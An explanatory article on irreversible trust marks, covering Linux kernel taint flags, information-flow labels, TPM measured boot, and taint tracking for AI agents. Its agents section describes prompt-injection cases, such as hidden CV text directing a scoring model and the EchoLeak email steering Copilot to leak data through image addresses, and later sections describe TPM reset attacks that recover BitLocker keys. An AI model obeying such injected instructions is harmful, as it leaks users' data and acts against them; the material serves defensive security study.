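# Irreversible trust loss in computing systems and lessons for AI agents

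## What an irreversible loss of trust is

Some computing systems record that they, or some of their data or processes, have come into contact with something untrusted, and whatever is marked cannot erase the record. The record is usually called a *mark* or *taint*. Operating systems, boot hardware, programming languages and web browsers have all used versions of this design. More recently, researchers have built it into AI agents, programs in which a language model reads outside content and acts for a user.

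For example, the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, sets a flag after certain events, such as someone loading a proprietary module (add-on code under a closed licence). The flag stays set even if an administrator unloads the module a minute later, because the kernel "remains not trustworthy", according to *Tainted kernels* in the Linux kernel documentation. The module could write anywhere in the kernel's memory while it was loaded, and unloading it removes its code but doesn't undo any changes it made there.

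### Why the mark has to stay

A later check that finds nothing may not justify clearing the mark, because the check usually runs on the system under suspicion.

*Help*, Johansson's Microsoft security column from about 2004, reviews the shortcuts that administrators try on a hacked machine. A patch closes the hole but leaves any back doors the attacker has added since. A virus scanner relies on the operating system to list the files, and an attacker's tool can falsify that list. The event logs may contain only what the attacker wants an investigator to read, and without reliable logs nobody can date the break-in, so the latest backup is suspect too. Johansson therefore recommends wiping the disk and rebuilding the system. A scanner is enough only if someone can guarantee that the machine was compromised by nothing except a single known virus, which had no back doors and didn't exploit a remotely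 reachable hole. That guarantee has to come from outside knowledge of the machine's history.

Bellovin's university lecture slides *After an Attack* (2015) describe a case in which Tripwire failed to detect a replaced file. Tripwire is a program that stores a cryptographic checksum of every file and later recomputes the checksums to find changes. An attacker had replaced `/sbin/init`, the first program that Linux runs at start-up, and had loaded a kernel module that intercepted file operations. The module supplied the malicious version when the start-up process opened the file and the genuine version when any other process did, including Tripwire, so the checksum matched. Bellovin advised keeping the checksums on physically safe media, reading the disk from another machine, and trusting no software on the suspect machine.

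Better tools have not eliminated the problem. In an advisory on attacks against Ivanti's remote-access appliances, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) warned that attackers could deceive Ivanti's own integrity checker and that an intruder might keep full control of a device even after a factory reset. Ivanti disputed the claim about resets, saying that CISA's technique came from a laboratory and does not work in live environments. They disagree less about the checker, which Ivanti describes as a complementary tool and recommends using alongside continuous monitoring.

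A marked system has not necessarily been harmed. According to the same kernel documentation, running a tainted kernel causes no problem most of the time. The mark means only that the grounds for confidence in the system are gone. That is a weaker claim than saying the system is compromised, and much easier to get right, but it also means that many healthy systems carry the mark.

### Marks on systems, marks on data, and lost privileges

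Writers on security use words like "taint" for several mechanisms that work quite differently.

The kernel's flag marks the whole machine and does not distinguish one file from another. A mark can also apply to individual pieces of data. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a command shell for AI agents that stores a trust label with each file, so a paper from the open web can be labeled "untrusted" while the user's own notes in the next folder are not. Anything a program derives from the paper inherits the label.

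A one-way loss of privileges is different again, because the process loses powers that it cannot get back. This can happen without a mark, as when a program gives up its administrator rights at start-up, before it has read anything. A marked system can also keep all its privileges, as the tainted kernel does.

The mechanisms often appear together, which is probably why people confuse them. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) builds on LIO, a programming library that keeps a "current label" for each running computation, summarizing everything it has read so far. In one example, a computation fetches a page from phony.com, and its label then shows phony.com as an influence. The label is a mark, and it leads to a lost privilege because the library raises an error if the computation next tries to write somewhere that requires the user's own level of trust.

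### Sources, sinks and scope

A *source* is a place where untrusted data enters, such as a network connection, a web page or an inbox. A *sink* is an operation that can do harm with such data, such as running a command or sending a message. *Propagation* is the rule for passing a mark from an input to whatever a program derives from it. If the rule has a gap, data can reach a sink without its mark.

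Every mark also has a *scope*, which is what it covers and how long it lasts, and a *reset*, the event that ends the scope. Within its scope the mark is *monotone*, meaning that trust can fall but never rise, so "irreversible" always means irreversible within some scope. For example, rebooting a Linux machine starts a new kernel with a clean record. The clean record is justified because the reboot also clears the memory that the module might have altered.

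Scopes vary widely. One of the shortest is in the Data Mark Machine, an abstract computer that *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) credits to Fenton. When a program on this machine enters a branch that depends on sensitive data, the machine saves its current security class on a stack and moves to a stricter one. It restores the old class when the program leaves the branch. The restriction has no exceptions within the branch, which may be only one instruction long.

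For the longest-lasting losses of trust, Bellovin gives the usual advice to reformat and reinstall, but notes that malware can also sit in the firmware of disks, keyboards and USB devices, so the owner may have to discard the hardware. Even that fails if an attacker has planted an exploit in a data file and the owner restores the file from backup onto the clean machine. A reset works only if nothing untrusted survives it unnoticed. Kim and colleagues keep their labels on the files themselves for a related reason. Files outlast the agent's conversation, and if the labels disappeared with it, the next conversation would have no record of them.

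### Labels and how they combine

An *integrity label* marks how far data or a process can be trusted, and a *confidentiality label* marks who may see the data. Both follow a combination rule that goes back to Denning's paper, which was mainly about keeping data secret.

Denning gave every piece of data a security class and defined an operator, written ⊕, that yields the class of any result computed from two inputs. The result's class depends only on the classes of the inputs, so adding two numbers gives a result of the same class as comparing them. Denning then showed that A ⊕ B has to be the *least upper bound* of A and B, which is the least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as both. Part of the argument is that if a system forbade copying a into c but allowed c := a + b, a program could set b to zero and copy a anyway.

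With two integrity values the whole rule fits in a small table.

| One input | Other input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| trusted | trusted | trusted |
| trusted | untrusted | untrusted |
| untrusted | trusted | untrusted |
| untrusted | untrusted | untrusted |

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write the values as T (trusted) and U (untrusted), with T ⊑ U meaning that trusted data may flow into an untrusted place but never the reverse. They combine labels with the "join", written ⊔. The loss of trust is irreversible because U ⊔ x = U for any label x. If a process joins its own label with the label of everything it reads, one untrusted input changes its label to U, and reading trusted data afterwards cannot change it back. The amount of untrusted data doesn't matter, so a single line from a stranger has the same effect as a whole untrusted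 website.

Confidentiality works the same way. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist from one request to the next, puts both kinds of label into one formula:

(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂)

Here c stands for confidentiality and i for integrity. The symbol ⊓ takes the lower of two values, because *SPA* ranks untrusted data at the bottom of its integrity scale, while Costa and colleagues put it at the top. In both systems, the result takes the more restrictive label. A comparison of a secret design document with a public web page is therefore labeled both secret and untrusted.

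Labels have no effect until a policy uses them. Kim and colleagues describe two basic policies. The integrity policy permits an action only if the decision to take it depends only on trusted inputs. The confidentiality policy permits sending data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

Information can move through a decision as well as by copying. In Denning's example, "if a = 0 then b := 0", suppose b starts at a nonzero value. Anyone who reads b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. A system that tracks only copied data will miss this kind of influence, called an *implicit flow*.

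If a rule can only tighten labels, everything eventually ends up under the tightest one. Practical systems therefore allow two deliberate exceptions. *Endorsement* treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, and *declassification* releases selected confidential data to someone its label excludes. Neither undermines the design as long as only someone other than the marked party, such as the user or an administrator, can grant it.

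### Agents and prompt injection

Costa and colleagues use *agent* to mean a language model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop. At each step the model receives the conversation so far. If it requests a tool, such as a web search or an email search, the surrounding program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer. The model's *context* is the text it receives at a given step. A *session* is one run that starts with a fresh context.

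Developers give the user's messages and the tools' results separate roles, but the program joins them all into one string before each query. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the agent will read, to redirect it. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre: a job candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve the application. Engineers fixed a similar weakness in databases by passing instructions and data separately. David C doubts that this fix will work for language models, because a model has no separate place for instructions and only predicts the next token, or word fragment, from all the text so far.

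*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from several universities and companies, goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. The conjecture rests on a long record of broken defences, not a proof. The case for a mark requires only that nobody can currently certify that a model has read hostile text and been unaffected. The model can't settle this itself, because its answer would come from the same context as the hostile text. Johansson gave much the same reason for not relying on virus scanners. Nor can anyone yet reliably trace which parts of a context influenced which parts of an answer, so the position paper gives the model's output the combined labels of all its inputs. Costa and colleagues mention early research on narrowing these to the labels of the messages that mattered, so the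 rule may loosen in time.

Even perfect detection of hidden instructions would not be enough. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scientific paper that praises itself and so biases a reviewing agent in its favour without giving it any instructions. Marking text by its source covers both this case and the CV. The mark can then stop the biased agent from, say, emailing an acceptance, but it cannot make the review fair.

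EchoLeak, a flaw in the widely used Microsoft 365 Copilot, could have let an outsider steal sensitive data by sending an employee one email with hidden instructions (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). When Copilot later retrieved the email to answer a question, the instructions would lead it to put sensitive data into the address of an image. The employee's software would then fetch the image automatically, sending the data to the attacker. Microsoft's injection detector missed the email because its wording seemed to address a human reader. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the private report to January 2025, the fix to May and the disclosure to 11 June. INCIBE rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10 (*CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

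David C relays a principle from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A stranger cannot read a company's files, so a model that has just read a stranger's email should not be able to read them either. To be effective, this restriction must be enforced outside the model by a *reference monitor*, code that checks every action before it happens.

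The comparison with a hacked computer fails in two ways. First, reading an email changes only the model's context, not the model itself, so starting a new session is a real reset and much easier than rebuilding a machine, provided that nothing the agent saved gets back into its context. The second difference is a reason for less strict rules. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) notes that classical integrity forbids untrusted inputs from influencing trusted outputs at all, and that a useful agent breaks this rule by design. For example, it pays the amount on an invoice that an attacker may have written.

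How well a design handles these pressures depends on what sets the mark, what carries it onward, what it forbids, and what clears it. In an email assistant with the two-value label, any message from outside the company might set the mark, and the join would carry it to everything the model produced afterwards. The monitor would then stop the assistant from sending anything out or loading images from other servers until the user opened a new session.

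## Linux kernel taint flags

The Linux kernel's taint value is a single number that records which of 20 kinds of event have happened since the machine started. Any user can read it from `/proc/sys/kernel/tainted`, where zero means that none has happened. The kernel copies the value into every crash report but does not attach it to other data, so a file that a tainted kernel writes to disk looks like any other file.

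### Decoding the value

The number is a *bit field*. Each kind of event has its own bit, numbered 0 to 19, and bit n adds 2ⁿ to the total when it is set. Each power of two can appear only once, so every total corresponds to exactly one combination of set bits.

The Linux kernel documentation uses 4609 as its example taint value. This is 4096 + 512 + 1, or 2¹² + 2⁹ + 2⁰, so bits 12, 9 and 0 are set. Bit 12 records an *out-of-tree* module, one built outside the kernel's official source code. Bit 9 records that the kernel issued a warning about its own state, and bit 0 records a proprietary module.

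Setting a bit that is already on changes nothing, so 4609 doesn't show how many proprietary modules the machine has loaded or whether the warning came before or after them. Taint flags combine through the same join as in the previous section, but with 20 separate marks instead of one.

The flags fall roughly into these groups, with the letter that stands for each one in crash reports:

| What the flags record | Flags, with bit and letter |
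|---|---|
| Code outside normal support | proprietary module (0, P); unfinished "staging" driver (10, C); out-of-tree module (12, O); unsigned module (13, E); live patch (15, K) |
| Forced actions | force-loaded module (1, F); force-unloaded module (3, R); replaced ACPI table, the firmware's description of the hardware (8, A) |
| Hardware and firmware faults | hardware outside its specification (2, S); error reported by the processor (4, M); bad memory page (5, B); workaround for a firmware bug (11, I) |
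| Earlier errors | serious kernel error (7, D); warning (9, W); soft lockup, a processor stuck in kernel code (14, L) |
| Tests, debugging and special builds | randomised memory layout (17, T); in-kernel test (18, N); debugging write to a device (19, J) |
| Requests from outside the kernel | request by a user program (6, U); Linux distributors' own purposes (16, X) |

The taint categories are imprecise. A bad memory page, for instance, can indicate faulty hardware or a kernel bug. The kernel also counts a module as proprietary when its licence is unknown.

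### Why the flag outlasts its cause

A crash report mostly shows the kernel's state at one instant. *Oops! What about a Million Kernel Oopses?* (Guo, Senna Tschudin and colleagues, 2013) points out that a long-running kernel cannot keep an unlimited history of its actions in memory. The taint value is a very small substitute for that history.

The history matters because damage can surface long after the event that caused it. According to *Reporting issues*, the Linux kernel documentation's guide to reporting bugs, the flag marks events that may lead to later errors that look totally unrelated. Suppose a faulty graphics module overwrites memory that the file system uses, and an administrator then unloads the module. An hour later, the file system crashes. The list of functions running at that moment may contain nothing from the graphics module, and if unloading had cleared the flag, the report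 would contain no hint of the module.

Crash reports show the taint value as letters near the top, with blanks for flags that are off. A kernel with the value 4609, for example, prints `Tainted: P W O`, and an untainted kernel prints `Not tainted`. The report's list of loaded modules also marks the individual modules that carry taint, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *bug hunting* guide. These marks are useful only while the module is loaded. Forced unloading has no per-module mark because the module is being removed anyway, according to a comment in Debian's copy of *panic.c*, the kernel source file that manages taint.

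An earlier error taints the kernel for the same reason. After an *oops*, a serious but recoverable error, the kernel keeps running but may behave strangely. Guo and colleagues print a report from a laptop that shows the letter D and a counter at 3, which means this was the third serious error since start-up. A developer would want to see the first error, because it may have caused the other two.

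### Why developers set tainted reports aside

A crash with foreign code in the kernel is laborious to investigate, even when the module's source is open, and may turn out to be someone else's bug. If the module is closed, investigating may be impossible because kernel developers have no access to its code, as Brown explains in *Zack's Kernel News*. In a comment under *Tracing unsigned modules* (Edge, 2014), Steven Rostedt, who maintains much of the kernel's tracing code, said that developers usually ask whether the user can reproduce the bug without the module, and ignore the report if not.

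The bug-reporting guide therefore asks users to remove the cause, restart the machine and reproduce the problem before they report it. Some users won't know their kernel is tainted, because packages such as Nvidia's proprietary graphics driver and VirtualBox can install modules silently. The guide makes an exception for staging drivers, which are in the official source but don't yet meet its quality standards. Users can report a problem with one of these drivers from a tainted kernel if the driver is the only cause of the taint.

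### What the value can trigger

By default, the taint mark is informational and blocks almost nothing. Programs keep running, the network stays up, and users keep all their permissions. The few automatic effects mostly concern debugging tools.

One of these tools is the kernel's lock checker, which watches how kernel code takes and releases locks and warns about patterns that could freeze the machine. The function that sets a taint flag, `add_taint()`, takes a second argument, chosen by the caller for each event, that specifies whether the lock checker is still reliable. If it isn't, the kernel switches the checker off and logs "Disabling lock debugging due to kernel taint". An ordinary warning leaves the checker running, but the source comments recommend switching it off when "something bad has gone wrong". This is probably because the checker keeps its records in memory that may now be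 corrupt, so its later warnings could be false.

The other case is tracing, in which developers insert *tracepoints* into kernel code to log what it does. Edge reports that the kernel did not activate tracepoints in modules that someone had force-loaded. Such a module may have been built for a different kernel version with a different memory layout, and tracing it could then crash the machine. When developers later added cryptographic signatures for modules, they reused the "forced" flag for modules without a valid signature. For a while, tracing failed in those modules too, with no error message, and Rostedt received bug reports from puzzled users.

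Desnoyers, in *Fix: module signature vs tracepoints*, proposed a separate flag because a missing signature does not make a crash likely. Ingo Molnar, another kernel developer, objected that the kernel should not make external modules easier to use. Rusty Russell, the module maintainer, accepted the patch only after Johannes Berg described a legitimate use, which was running newer hardware drivers on an older kernel. The result is today's flag E. Using one flag for two causes was a small inaccuracy while the flag only informed people. It became a fault once other code attached a restriction to the flag, because the restriction made sense for only one cause.

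#### Writing to the value

An administrator can write to `/proc/sys/kernel/tainted`, but a write can only add bits. The comment above the relevant function in Debian's copy reads "Taint values can only be increased". The kernel first checks that the writer has administrator rights, then calls `add_taint()` for each bit that is on in the submitted number. `add_taint()` cannot switch a bit off. If the value is 4609, writing 64 changes it to 4673, while writing 0 succeeds but leaves it at 4609.

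The kernel does not check that the event really happened, so an administrator can write 1, the value for a proprietary module, when no such module was loaded. The interface therefore allows a false taint but not a false clean record. A false taint is the safer error for a value that people use to decide what to trust.

#### Stopping the machine

The boot option `panic_on_taint` makes the kernel *panic*, or halt with an error message, when any of the chosen taint flags is set. Its value is a hexadecimal number that selects the flags to watch. For example, `panic_on_taint=0x20` (32 in decimal) watches bit 5, which marks a bad memory page. Whenever `add_taint()` runs, it records the new flag, then compares the whole taint value with the watched flags and triggers a panic if they overlap.

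The option helps mainly with debugging. According to the documentation by Aquini, the developer who added it, the panic triggers a crash dump, a copy of memory that developers can study afterwards. The copy shows the kernel close to the moment when things went wrong. An administrator could also use the option as a security policy, for example to stop any kernel that loads an unsigned module.

False marks were harmless when the value only informed people, but under this policy a program with administrator rights can halt the machine by writing a watched flag to the file. The `nousertaint` suffix makes the kernel reject any write that includes a watched flag. The kernel can still set the flag itself when the event occurs.

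### Marks that inform and marks that enforce

A mark *informs* if it leaves a record for someone to interpret later, and *enforces* if software refuses or stops something because of it. The Linux kernel can treat a missing module signature either way. According to the kernel documentation's *Kernel module signing facility*, a kernel in "permissive" mode loads an unsigned module and sets flag E, while one in "restrictive" mode refuses to load it. The builder of the kernel can choose restrictive mode, or an administrator can switch it on at start-up with `module.sig_enforce=1`.

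In permissive mode, the kernel loads an unsigned module and sets a taint flag. But if it holds the key for a module's signature and the signature does not match, it refuses the module whatever the setting. A missing signature only means that nobody has vouched for the code, whereas a wrong one is evidence that the file has changed since someone signed it.

Refusing to load a module prevents its code from running. `panic_on_taint` also enforces a policy, but it acts after the kernel has recorded an event, when a memory fault or an oops may already have caused damage. It limits how long a suspect kernel keeps running but cannot undo that damage.

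Enforcement is also much harder to tolerate when the mark is wrong. A reader of Edge's article argued that administrators who force a module to load have accepted the risk of a crash, so the kernel should warn them and let them trace the module anyway. Rostedt conceded that the reader had a point and that blocking was a policy choice, but still wanted to keep tracing away from proprietary modules for licensing rather than technical reasons. Even a mark that only provides information can annoy people. Brown describes a patch by Matthew Garrett that would have let users decide, when building a kernel, whether unsigned modules taint it.

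### Limits of the mark

The official interface only allows taint bits to be turned on. But the taint value is an ordinary variable in kernel memory, which a loaded module can write to directly. A hostile module could therefore set the value to zero and leave the kernel reporting that it is clean, much as the module in Bellovin's example showed Tripwire a clean copy of a replaced file. The taint value is a reasonable record of accidents and of honest administrators' choices, but a record that must withstand an attacker inside the kernel has to be stored where the kernel cannot rewrite it, as boot measurements are.

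An attacker may also exploit a kernel vulnerability without setting a taint flag, because none of the 20 flags records an exploit unless it causes an oops or a warning. A value of zero means only that the kernel detected none of the listed events.

Several flags record events that are usually harmless. Flag N means someone ran a built-in test. Flag K means an administrator replaced some kernel code while the machine was running, often to install a security fix without a restart. Flag T is on from startup and means the builder chose to shuffle the layout of the kernel's data structures. This protects against attacks but makes crashes harder to analyse.

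Restarting the machine resets the value to zero, or to flag T alone on a kernel built that way. The kernel does not inspect the disk before resetting the value, so a program that an attacker installed there survives the restart unflagged. The opposite problem is more common: a machine that needs a proprietary driver loads it at every start and is tainted again within seconds. An administrator can also configure a machine to restart automatically after a panic, which resets the value even if nobody has investigated the cause.

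### What a common mark is still worth

Guo and colleagues studied 187,342 crash reports that Red Hat, a Linux company, collected between September 2012 and April 2013. Slightly more than half of the reports with taint information carried at least one flag, and about two thirds of those tainted reports involved no proprietary module. Of all the reports with taint information, 28% showed an earlier warning and 6% an earlier serious error. These figures describe crashes, not all running machines, and most of the reports came from Debian and Fedora, two distributions that made reporting easy. The data also predate several of today's flags. Still, taint was too common in these reports to mean that something unusual had happened.

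Kernel developers had already argued over reports from tainted kernels in December 2007, in a mailing-list thread titled *Top kernel oopses/warnings this week*. Stefan Richter thought these reports had less value and proposed hiding them until the same crash turned up in an untainted kernel. Jones (2007) disagreed, because it is useful to know when every copy of a crash came from a kernel with the same module, especially if no untainted copies appear. Van de Ven (2007) wanted to track the taint mark so that developers could see which crashes they could skip.

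A simple calculation supports Jones. If a module is present on 10% of the machines that send reports and has nothing to do with a crash, the chance that five independent reports of that crash all list it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the reports are instead marked only "tainted", as half of all reports are in this example, the chance that all five carry the mark is 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32, which is weak evidence of a cause. A common mark keeps most of its value if its cause is recorded with it and people can compare marked cases with unmarked ones. The calculation assumes that the reports are independent, but Guo and colleagues found that one of the reporting tools could submit the same crash twice after a restart.

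## Boot measurements and security fuses in hardware

A hostile kernel module can overwrite the Linux taint value because the value is stored in ordinary memory. Many computers keep another record, of the software that started them, in a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), where the operating system cannot rewrite it. The TPM is a security component that also protects encryption keys. Some machines have a separate TPM chip on the motherboard, and others run the TPM as firmware inside the processor package.

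The TPM's record of a boot normally lasts until the machine restarts. Samsung phones also have a fuse that they blow when they detect unapproved software, and it stays blown for the life of the circuit board.

### Refusing code and recording it

A computer starts in stages. The firmware runs first and loads a boot loader from the disk, and the boot loader loads the operating system's kernel. With *secure boot*, each stage checks the digital signature on the next one and refuses to run it if no approved party signed it. With *measured boot*, each stage computes a *hash* of the next one, a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the code changes. The stage sends this *measurement* to the TPM and then runs the code regardless of the hash.

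PCs commonly measure boot software as well as checking its signature, because a valid signature doesn't show which version is running. According to *On Secure Boot, TPMs, SBAT, and downgrades*, by the security firm Neodyme, almost every PC accepts two Microsoft certificates, one for Windows boot loaders and one for everything else, such as Linux. An old Windows boot loader with a known flaw still has a valid signature. The firmware also keeps a list of forbidden code, but the list usually has room for only 32 kilobytes, and a single incident in 2020 used about 10 of them. Microsoft could not realistically list every flawed boot loader it has signed over 15 years. Measurements distinguish these versions because each has its own hash. Samsung gives the same reason for using both methods on its phones.

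Each boot stage measures the next one before running it, so a component normally doesn't report its own hash. An altered boot loader can send a false hash for the kernel, but by then the firmware has already recorded the boot loader's own hash.

The first stage is the weak point because nothing runs before it that could measure it. In the open-source firmware coreboot, the first block of code measures itself, so an attacker who alters that block could make it report the original hash. As coreboot's *Measured Boot* explains, Intel and AMD responded with processors that can check a signature on the earliest code. On these machines, the whole chain of measurements depends on that one secure-boot check.

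### The extend rule

A typical TPM has 24 *platform configuration registers*, or PCRs, each of which holds one hash. Software cannot write a chosen value into a PCR. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the industry specification for TPMs, a PCR changes in only two ways. One is a reset, and the other is an operation called *extend*:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

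Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means that the TPM joins the two values end to end before hashing them. If a register starts at zero and the firmware, boot loader and kernel have the hashes f, b and k, a three-step boot produces these values:

P₁ = H(0 || f)

P₂ = H(P₁ || b)

P₃ = H(P₂ || k)

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy formula for H that multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The table compares a normal boot with one in which an attacker has altered the boot loader, changing its measurement from 305 to 306.

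| Stage | Normal measurement | Normal register | Measurement after attack | Register after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Boot loader | 305 | 77 | 306 | 78 |
| Kernel | 777 | 164 | 777 | 195 |

The kernel is the same in both boots, but the register still differs after the kernel is measured. Each new input includes the register's old value, so the difference carries into every later value.

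The toy formula can be worked backwards, which shows why the TPM needs a real hash. If the register holds 195 and an attacker wants 164, they can calculate that 31 × 195 is 6045, so a further measurement of 119 gives 6164 and returns the register to 164. Nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256. The attacker would have to guess, with about one chance in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷, of success on each try. Sending the genuine boot loader's hash afterwards doesn't help either, because the register would then hold the value for "altered boot loader, then genuine boot loader", which differs from the value for the genuine one alone.

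A Platform Configuration Register (PCR) value indicates whether a machine can be trusted only when it is compared with an expected value. Healthy boots and legitimate firmware updates also change the registers, so a reading of 195 signals a problem only to someone who knows it should have been 164. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) keeps an accurate history, but whoever chooses the expected value and compares it with the register decides whether to trust the machine.

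The record also covers only what earlier stages measured when they loaded it. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the kernel an hour after start-up, the boot registers do not change.

A restart returns the TPM's boot registers to their starting values. Clearing the record is justified because the first boot stage also runs again and begins a new chain of measurements. The Trusted Computing Group therefore wants it to be impossible to reset the TPM without restarting the code that takes the first measurement, or to restart that code without resetting the TPM.

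### Sealing a disk key

PCRs have two main uses, which UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* describes as forward-looking and backward-looking. The forward-looking use is *sealing*, in which a program encrypts a secret so that the TPM releases it only if certain registers hold values the program specified in advance. The TPM compares the values but has no built-in standard for which ones are good.

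BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, seals its key this way. If someone steals a laptop and starts it from their own USB stick, the registers should differ from the expected values, and the TPM will not release the key. Microsoft has used two sets of registers:

| Register | What it records | Older set | Current default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Firmware code | yes | no |
| 2 | Code from add-in cards | yes | no |
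| 4 | Boot loader code | yes | no |
| 7 | Secure Boot settings, and which certificate approved the boot loader | no | yes |
| 11 | Whether the Windows boot manager has handed over control | yes | yes |

According to Microsoft's *BitLocker drive encryption in Windows 11 for OEMs*, BitLocker still falls back to the older set on machines where register 7 has unexpected contents.

Windows uses register 11 as a lock by sealing the key to a value of zero in that register. The boot manager, the first piece of Windows to run, obtains the key and then changes register 11 before it starts any other loader, "legitimate or rogue" (Microsoft, *BitLocker countermeasures*). Software that runs later cannot get the key from the TPM until the next restart. This one-way loss of privilege happens on every healthy start and does not depend on any suspicion. The lock gives no protection if the machine starts Linux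 without the Windows boot manager, because register 11 then stays at zero. Register 7 covers that case because it records that a different certificate approved the boot loader.

When the registers do not match, BitLocker enters recovery mode and asks for a recovery password. Entering the password is a form of endorsement, in which a person with knowledge from outside the machine takes responsibility for unlocking the disk. The registers stay unchanged. Because the mismatch blocks only the automatic release of the key, a false alarm is a nuisance for most users, but those who haven't kept the password may lose access to their data.

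Updates cause most of the difficulty because they change the measurements for legitimate reasons. The administrator can suspend BitLocker, install the update and restart the machine. Microsoft explains that when protection resumes, BitLocker reseals the key to the new values. This is necessary because the register cannot be set to match the old ones. Neodyme points out that the disk is unprotected while BitLocker is suspended.

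The choice of registers determines how often false alarms happen. Register 4 changes with every new boot loader, while register 7 usually stays the same as long as the same certificate approves the boot loader. An old, flawed Windows boot loader therefore produces the same value in register 7 as a current one. In 2024 Microsoft added register 4 to the default set to fix a BitLocker bypass. Some untampered machines with incompatible firmware then began requiring recovery passwords, so Microsoft withdrew the change a month later. It directed customers who wanted the protection to an optional update that revokes the old signing certificate.

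### Proving a machine's state to someone else

In *remote attestation*, a machine shows another computer what software it has started. The machine's TPM signs a summary of its registers with a key that never leaves the TPM. The machine then sends the signed summary along with the *event log*, a list of everything the boot stages measured.

The log is ordinary data stored outside the TPM, so an attacker can edit it. The other computer, called the verifier, checks for edits by replaying the log. It starts with the register's initial value, applies the extend rule to each entry in order, and compares the result with the signed value. The two will differ if anyone has removed, changed or reordered an entry. The verifier needs both the register and the log because the register's value is hard to forge but doesn't reveal the individual measurements.

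A sample log from coreboot has 20 entries, each giving the register, the hash and the component's name. Neodyme counted around 100 measurements on one Windows machine. A verifier can search such a log to check, for example, whether Secure Boot was on.

Microsoft applies this to the servers in Azure, its cloud platform. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes a separate, locked-down service that checks each server's log before the server may handle customer data. Among other things, the service checks that Secure Boot is active with the right keys and that nobody has enabled debugging tools. A server that fails loses nearly all communication with the rest of the fleet and can return only after staff have investigated the cause and made repairs. This is stricter than clearing the mark by restarting, which would not remove a cause stored on the disk.

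The verifier also needs to know what a good log looks like, which is hard to find out because firmware comes from many manufacturers and changes with updates. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, reports that the attestation services of Intel, Google and Microsoft check properties of the log rather than requiring exact register values. Organisations that run attestation at scale build their own lists of good measurements by recording machines they already believe to be clean. If one of those machines was compromised, its measurements go on the list too.

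### Attacks on the reset

Sealing and attestation both depend on the registers returning to zero only when the machine restarts. The attacks below break this assumption without breaking the hash function. If an attacker can reset the TPM while hostile software keeps running, that software can then extend the registers with the measurements of a healthy boot. The event log helps the attacker because it lists those measurements in the right order.

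#### Sleep

*A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to do this through sleep mode. The TPM loses power when a computer sleeps, so the operating system is supposed to send it a command to save its registers first. On waking, the firmware sends a command to restore them. A compromised operating system can skip the save command, which leaves the TPM with nothing to restore.

The two versions of the TPM specification treated this case differently. Under version 1.2, the TPM went into failure mode and was unusable until the system restarted. Under version 2.0, it returned an error and waited for another command, and the specification called for the firmware to take "corrective action", which it did not clearly define. On the vulnerable machines, the TPM came back with empty registers, and the attacker's software could then fill them with good measurements. The attack needs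 control of the operating system but no physical access.

Han and colleagues tested eleven configurations. They could reset the TPM on all six with version 2.0 and on none of the five with version 1.2. Four of those five went into failure mode, and the fifth kept its registers through sleep. One Dell model, with the same firmware, was vulnerable with TPM 2.0 but not with TPM 1.2. On one Gigabyte machine the reset worked but the forgery failed, because the log included entries that the firmware had never sent to the TPM, so even an honest verifier replaying the log could not have reproduced the register values.

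They recommended that version 2.0 go back to entering failure mode when the record is lost, because a lost record should count as a reason for distrust and version 2.0 treated it as a fresh start. Intel and Dell began work on firmware patches. The specification's 2019 revision still has the TPM return an error and relies on the firmware to prevent forged values, so protection depends on each manufacturer doing this correctly.

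A second attack in the same paper targeted tboot, a program that begins a new chain of measurements without a full restart. The measurement of tboot covered its code and constants but left out data that could change, including pointers that determined which functions would run. Han and colleagues redirected those pointers, and the measurements did not reveal the change. Their patch is now part of tboot.

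#### Separate TPM chips

A separate chip can also lose power or receive a reset signal independently of the rest of the computer. Kauer demonstrated a physical reset of this kind in 2007. In *Not Discrete Enough*, Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025) examined whether it still worked on newer TPMs, assuming an attacker with a stolen laptop. They tested a desktop motherboard and a Lenovo ThinkPad T480 with the same model of TPM chip, and on both they reset the chip while the computer kept running their own copy of Linux.

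They then rebuilt the value that register 7 would have had after a Windows start. The log from a Linux start lists the wrong certificate, so they had to reconstruct the Windows entry themselves. They didn't need to change register 11, because its expected value is zero, which is also its value after a reset. The TPM then released the BitLocker key, and the whole attack took about ten minutes.

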